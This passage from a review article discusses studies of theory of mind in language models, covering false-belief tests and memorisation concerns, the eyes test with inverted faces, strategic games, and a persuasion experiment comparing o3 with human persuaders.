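Another reviewer, a specialist in theory of mind, opposed publication in both rounds, mainly because GPT-4 might have memorised the published tests. If a child works out 241 × 3,728 on the spot, a teacher can be fairly sure that the child knows how to multiply. But if a machine's training data contain 10,000 copies of that problem with its answer, a correct answer doesn't show that the machine can multiply. If it then gets 361 × 1,261 wrong, there is good reason to doubt that it ever learned to. Likewise, a false belief story is a good test for a four-year-old, who has not read thousands of them, but it is the least demanding test for a language model.

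The reviewer did not think the team's new false belief stories solved this, because they kept the old plot and GPT-4 could fail when a story departed slightly from it. In the reviewer's example, Anna puts concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves the purse with Beth, who thinks about taking them out but doesn't. Beth moves them to the front pocket only after Anna comes back. GPT-4 answered that Anna would look in the side pocket, as she would in the old plot. The example is imperfect because the story never states that Anna saw Beth move the tickets. The reviewer also guessed that psychologists skimming the story might make the same mistake.

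The reviewer also questioned the team's explanation that GPT-4 scored low on the faux pas test because it was too cautious to go beyond what a story states. If so, the reviewer argued, GPT-4 should have failed the hinting test too, because a hint leaves the request unstated. The team answered that the model is invited to speculate in the hinting test but must commit to a conclusion in the faux pas test. This is plausible, and the team could test it by asking yes-or-no questions about the hints, but it reported no such test in its reply.

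### The altered stories

The team took the point about small changes more seriously. They altered three stories in the ways Ullman had, which gave 15 items, and tested the models on them. In one kind of alteration, the containers are transparent, so a returning character can see where the object is. The models did badly, as Ullman had found. But the team also gave each item to 50 people, and people failed half of the items. These results suggest that Ullman was wrong to assume that such changes would not matter to anyone with theory of mind.

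People did worst on stories in which the character could learn the truth only after returning. Someone who answers that the character will go to the original hiding place may have missed a detail, or may expect the character to head there before looking around. Neither would suggest that they lack theory of mind.

This did not persuade the reviewer, who thought the models did much worse than people. The reviewer argued that a machine that fails new multiplication problems should not get credit just because people sometimes fail them too, and complained that the team had not looked into whether people and models went wrong in the same way.

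The team had also argued that the altered stories test physical knowledge, such as an understanding of transparency, that has nothing to do with theory of mind. The reviewer replied that the original stories do too, since following them requires understanding that a person outside a room cannot see into it. In its last reply, the team said the failures were hard to interpret, because a model might be sticking to the familiar plot or might not understand transparency. The journal accepted the paper with this point unresolved.

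The human results are a good reason to discount the items that people failed, but a model's failures on items that people passed still count against it. Blaming those failures on a poor grasp of transparency is also a weak defence, because working out what someone can see is often part of working out what they believe. Settling the matter would require comparing the wrong answers of people and models item by item.

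### Reading eyes

The group's next study, *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues, 2024), did compare errors, though on a different test. It used GPT-4o, a model that accepts images as well as text. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, participants see 36 photographs of people's eyes and choose which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. The team gave the test to 51 people, who saw some photographs upright and others upside down. They gave it to GPT-4o 25 times with upright photographs and 25 times with upside-down ones.

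GPT-4o did better than people on upright photographs of eyes and worse on inverted ones. Inverting the photographs halved people's odds of choosing the right word and cut GPT-4o's by a factor of almost 12.

The photographs came from magazines, and thousands of papers cite the test, so GPT-4o might have seen the answers in training. All the faces were also White. The team therefore repeated the experiment with a newer, multiracial version, whose designers published it in April 2024, about six months after GPT-4o's training data end. They tested 400 people and ran GPT-4o 400 times, 200 for each orientation, and found the same pattern. Memorised answers are a less likely explanation for this result, though more than 9,000 people had taken the new test before its publication, so the photographs may have been online earlier.

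With inverted faces, GPT-4o scored below the 25% expected from guessing, while people stayed above it. This suggests that GPT-4o consistently chose particular wrong words. To measure this, the team ranked the three wrong words by how often each was chosen and fitted a curve in which the probability of the word at rank *x* is proportional to e^(−λx). When λ is zero, errors are spread evenly across the three words, and as λ grows, they concentrate on one. GPT-4o's errors were much more concentrated than people's for both upright and inverted faces.

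The team also calculated how much the errors revealed about the photograph. If someone always mistakes "threatening" for "angry" and never gives "angry" for anything else, even the wrong answer identifies what the photograph showed. The measure is

(I − I_flat) / (I_conc − I_flat)

where I is the information that all the answers carry about the mental state shown. I_flat is what they would carry with the errors spread evenly, and I_conc is what they would carry with the errors as informative as possible. The result is 0 if the pattern of errors adds nothing and 1 if it adds as much as it could. GPT-4o's errors carried more information than people's, especially for upright faces, so it was picking up something about the mental state even when it chose the wrong word.

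Strachan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and people process this information in fundamentally different ways. But as in the earlier study, all of GPT-4o's runs come from one system, so the combined errors of many people would be more scattered even if each person were perfectly consistent. The difference remained when the team repeated the analysis with groups of people whose scores had the same average and spread as GPT-4o's, but two people with the same score can still make different mistakes. Testing the same people several times would be better.

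The comparison between orientations is more convincing. People made similar mistakes whichever way up the eyes were, but GPT-4o did not. When people misread "threatening" eyes, they tended to choose "angry" in both orientations. GPT-4o also chose "angry" for upright eyes, but for inverted eyes it systematically chose "scared", the mistake people were least likely to make. Accuracy alone would have shown only that GPT-4o did worse with inverted eyes. But OpenAI warns that its models have trouble with rotated images, so the problem may be in processing the picture, just as the trouble with the altered stories may be in understanding transparency.

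The preprint also reported that GPT-4o was more accurate with White faces than with non-White ones, while people showed no overall difference. The abstract of the journal version, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), omits this result and the preprint's description of the inversion effect as human-like. Leaving the result out of the abstract does not mean the team withdrew it. The abstract's claims about accuracy, orientation and errors are otherwise the same.

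### Using theory of mind with a partner

In all of these tests, the model reads about people or looks at pictures of them but never interacts with anyone. Strachan told Dolan that there was "no evidence yet" that language models could use their inferences to guide interactions with people as humans do. He wanted to study this next, along with how people behave towards an AI that seems to have theory of mind. Other groups have since published relevant results.

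In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues used two games that reward predicting an opponent. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked the player's choices and accounted for how the player would react to its own choices. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5's earnings did not differ detectably from those of 67 people. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 outscored people against all three programs it faced. It did better against more sophisticated programs, while people did slightly worse.

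The comparison gave GPT-5 an advantage, because it could see the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember them and choose within a few seconds. A player could also beat a program by finding a pattern in its moves, without thinking about beliefs. Sohail and colleagues tried to rule this out by fitting several models of strategic reasoning to the choices. In the inspection game, GPT-5's choices best fit a model in which the player considers how the opponent will react. But simulations from that model switched between working and shirking on 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5, so the model does not fully describe how GPT-5 played.

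Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the false belief test by having models create a character's belief rather than report it. The models did this by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. The 600 tasks covered 120 goals, each in five settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks. It was the only one of six models to outperform a group of 40 people, though its success varied more across settings.

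The same study allows a direct test of Strachan's distinction, because the team turned each task into ordinary questions about who believed what. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the questions correctly 81–84% of the time but achieved the goal only 34–48% of the time. For these models, Strachan was right that answering questions about beliefs is different from acting on them. GPT-5 had no such gap, scoring 77% on the questions and 80% on the goals. It achieved the goal on 74 tasks where it got a question wrong, so question-and-answer tests can also underestimate a model. However, unlike most people, the characters in these tasks had no aims of their own and went wherever they were sent.

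Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did use human partners in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the facts about the proposals, but the target knows only some. Learning two particular facts would win the target over, while learning all of them would lead the target to choose a different proposal. The persuader therefore needs to know what the target knows and values. In the "revealed" condition the persuader can see this from the start, and in the "hidden" condition has to ask or work it out.

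The table shows how often OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, and human persuaders succeeded.

| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that responds only to the facts | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

o3 did badly against the program unless it could see what the target knew and wanted. When this information was hidden, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. It did at least as well as human persuaders when the targets were human, but its lead in the hidden condition was not statistically significant, and the 94% comes from only 18 games.

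Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning around their mental states. As evidence, they calculated that if the program had received the facts o3 gave people with assigned values in the hidden condition, it would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of those games. But the figure was also 2% for human persuaders, who presumably do have theory of mind. The calculation therefore shows that persuading a person in this game doesn't require careful planning around beliefs, but not that o3 is incapable of such planning.

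The evidence that o3 lacks this ability comes mainly from its 6% against the program. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this could also reflect trouble planning over several steps, or trouble with a partner that never volunteers information. They did not test GPT-5, which did well in Slater's tasks when it had to plan around beliefs, so it is unclear whether the weakness extends beyond o3. A good next experiment would test GPT-5 or a later model in the hidden condition, with human targets whom only the right facts could persuade.
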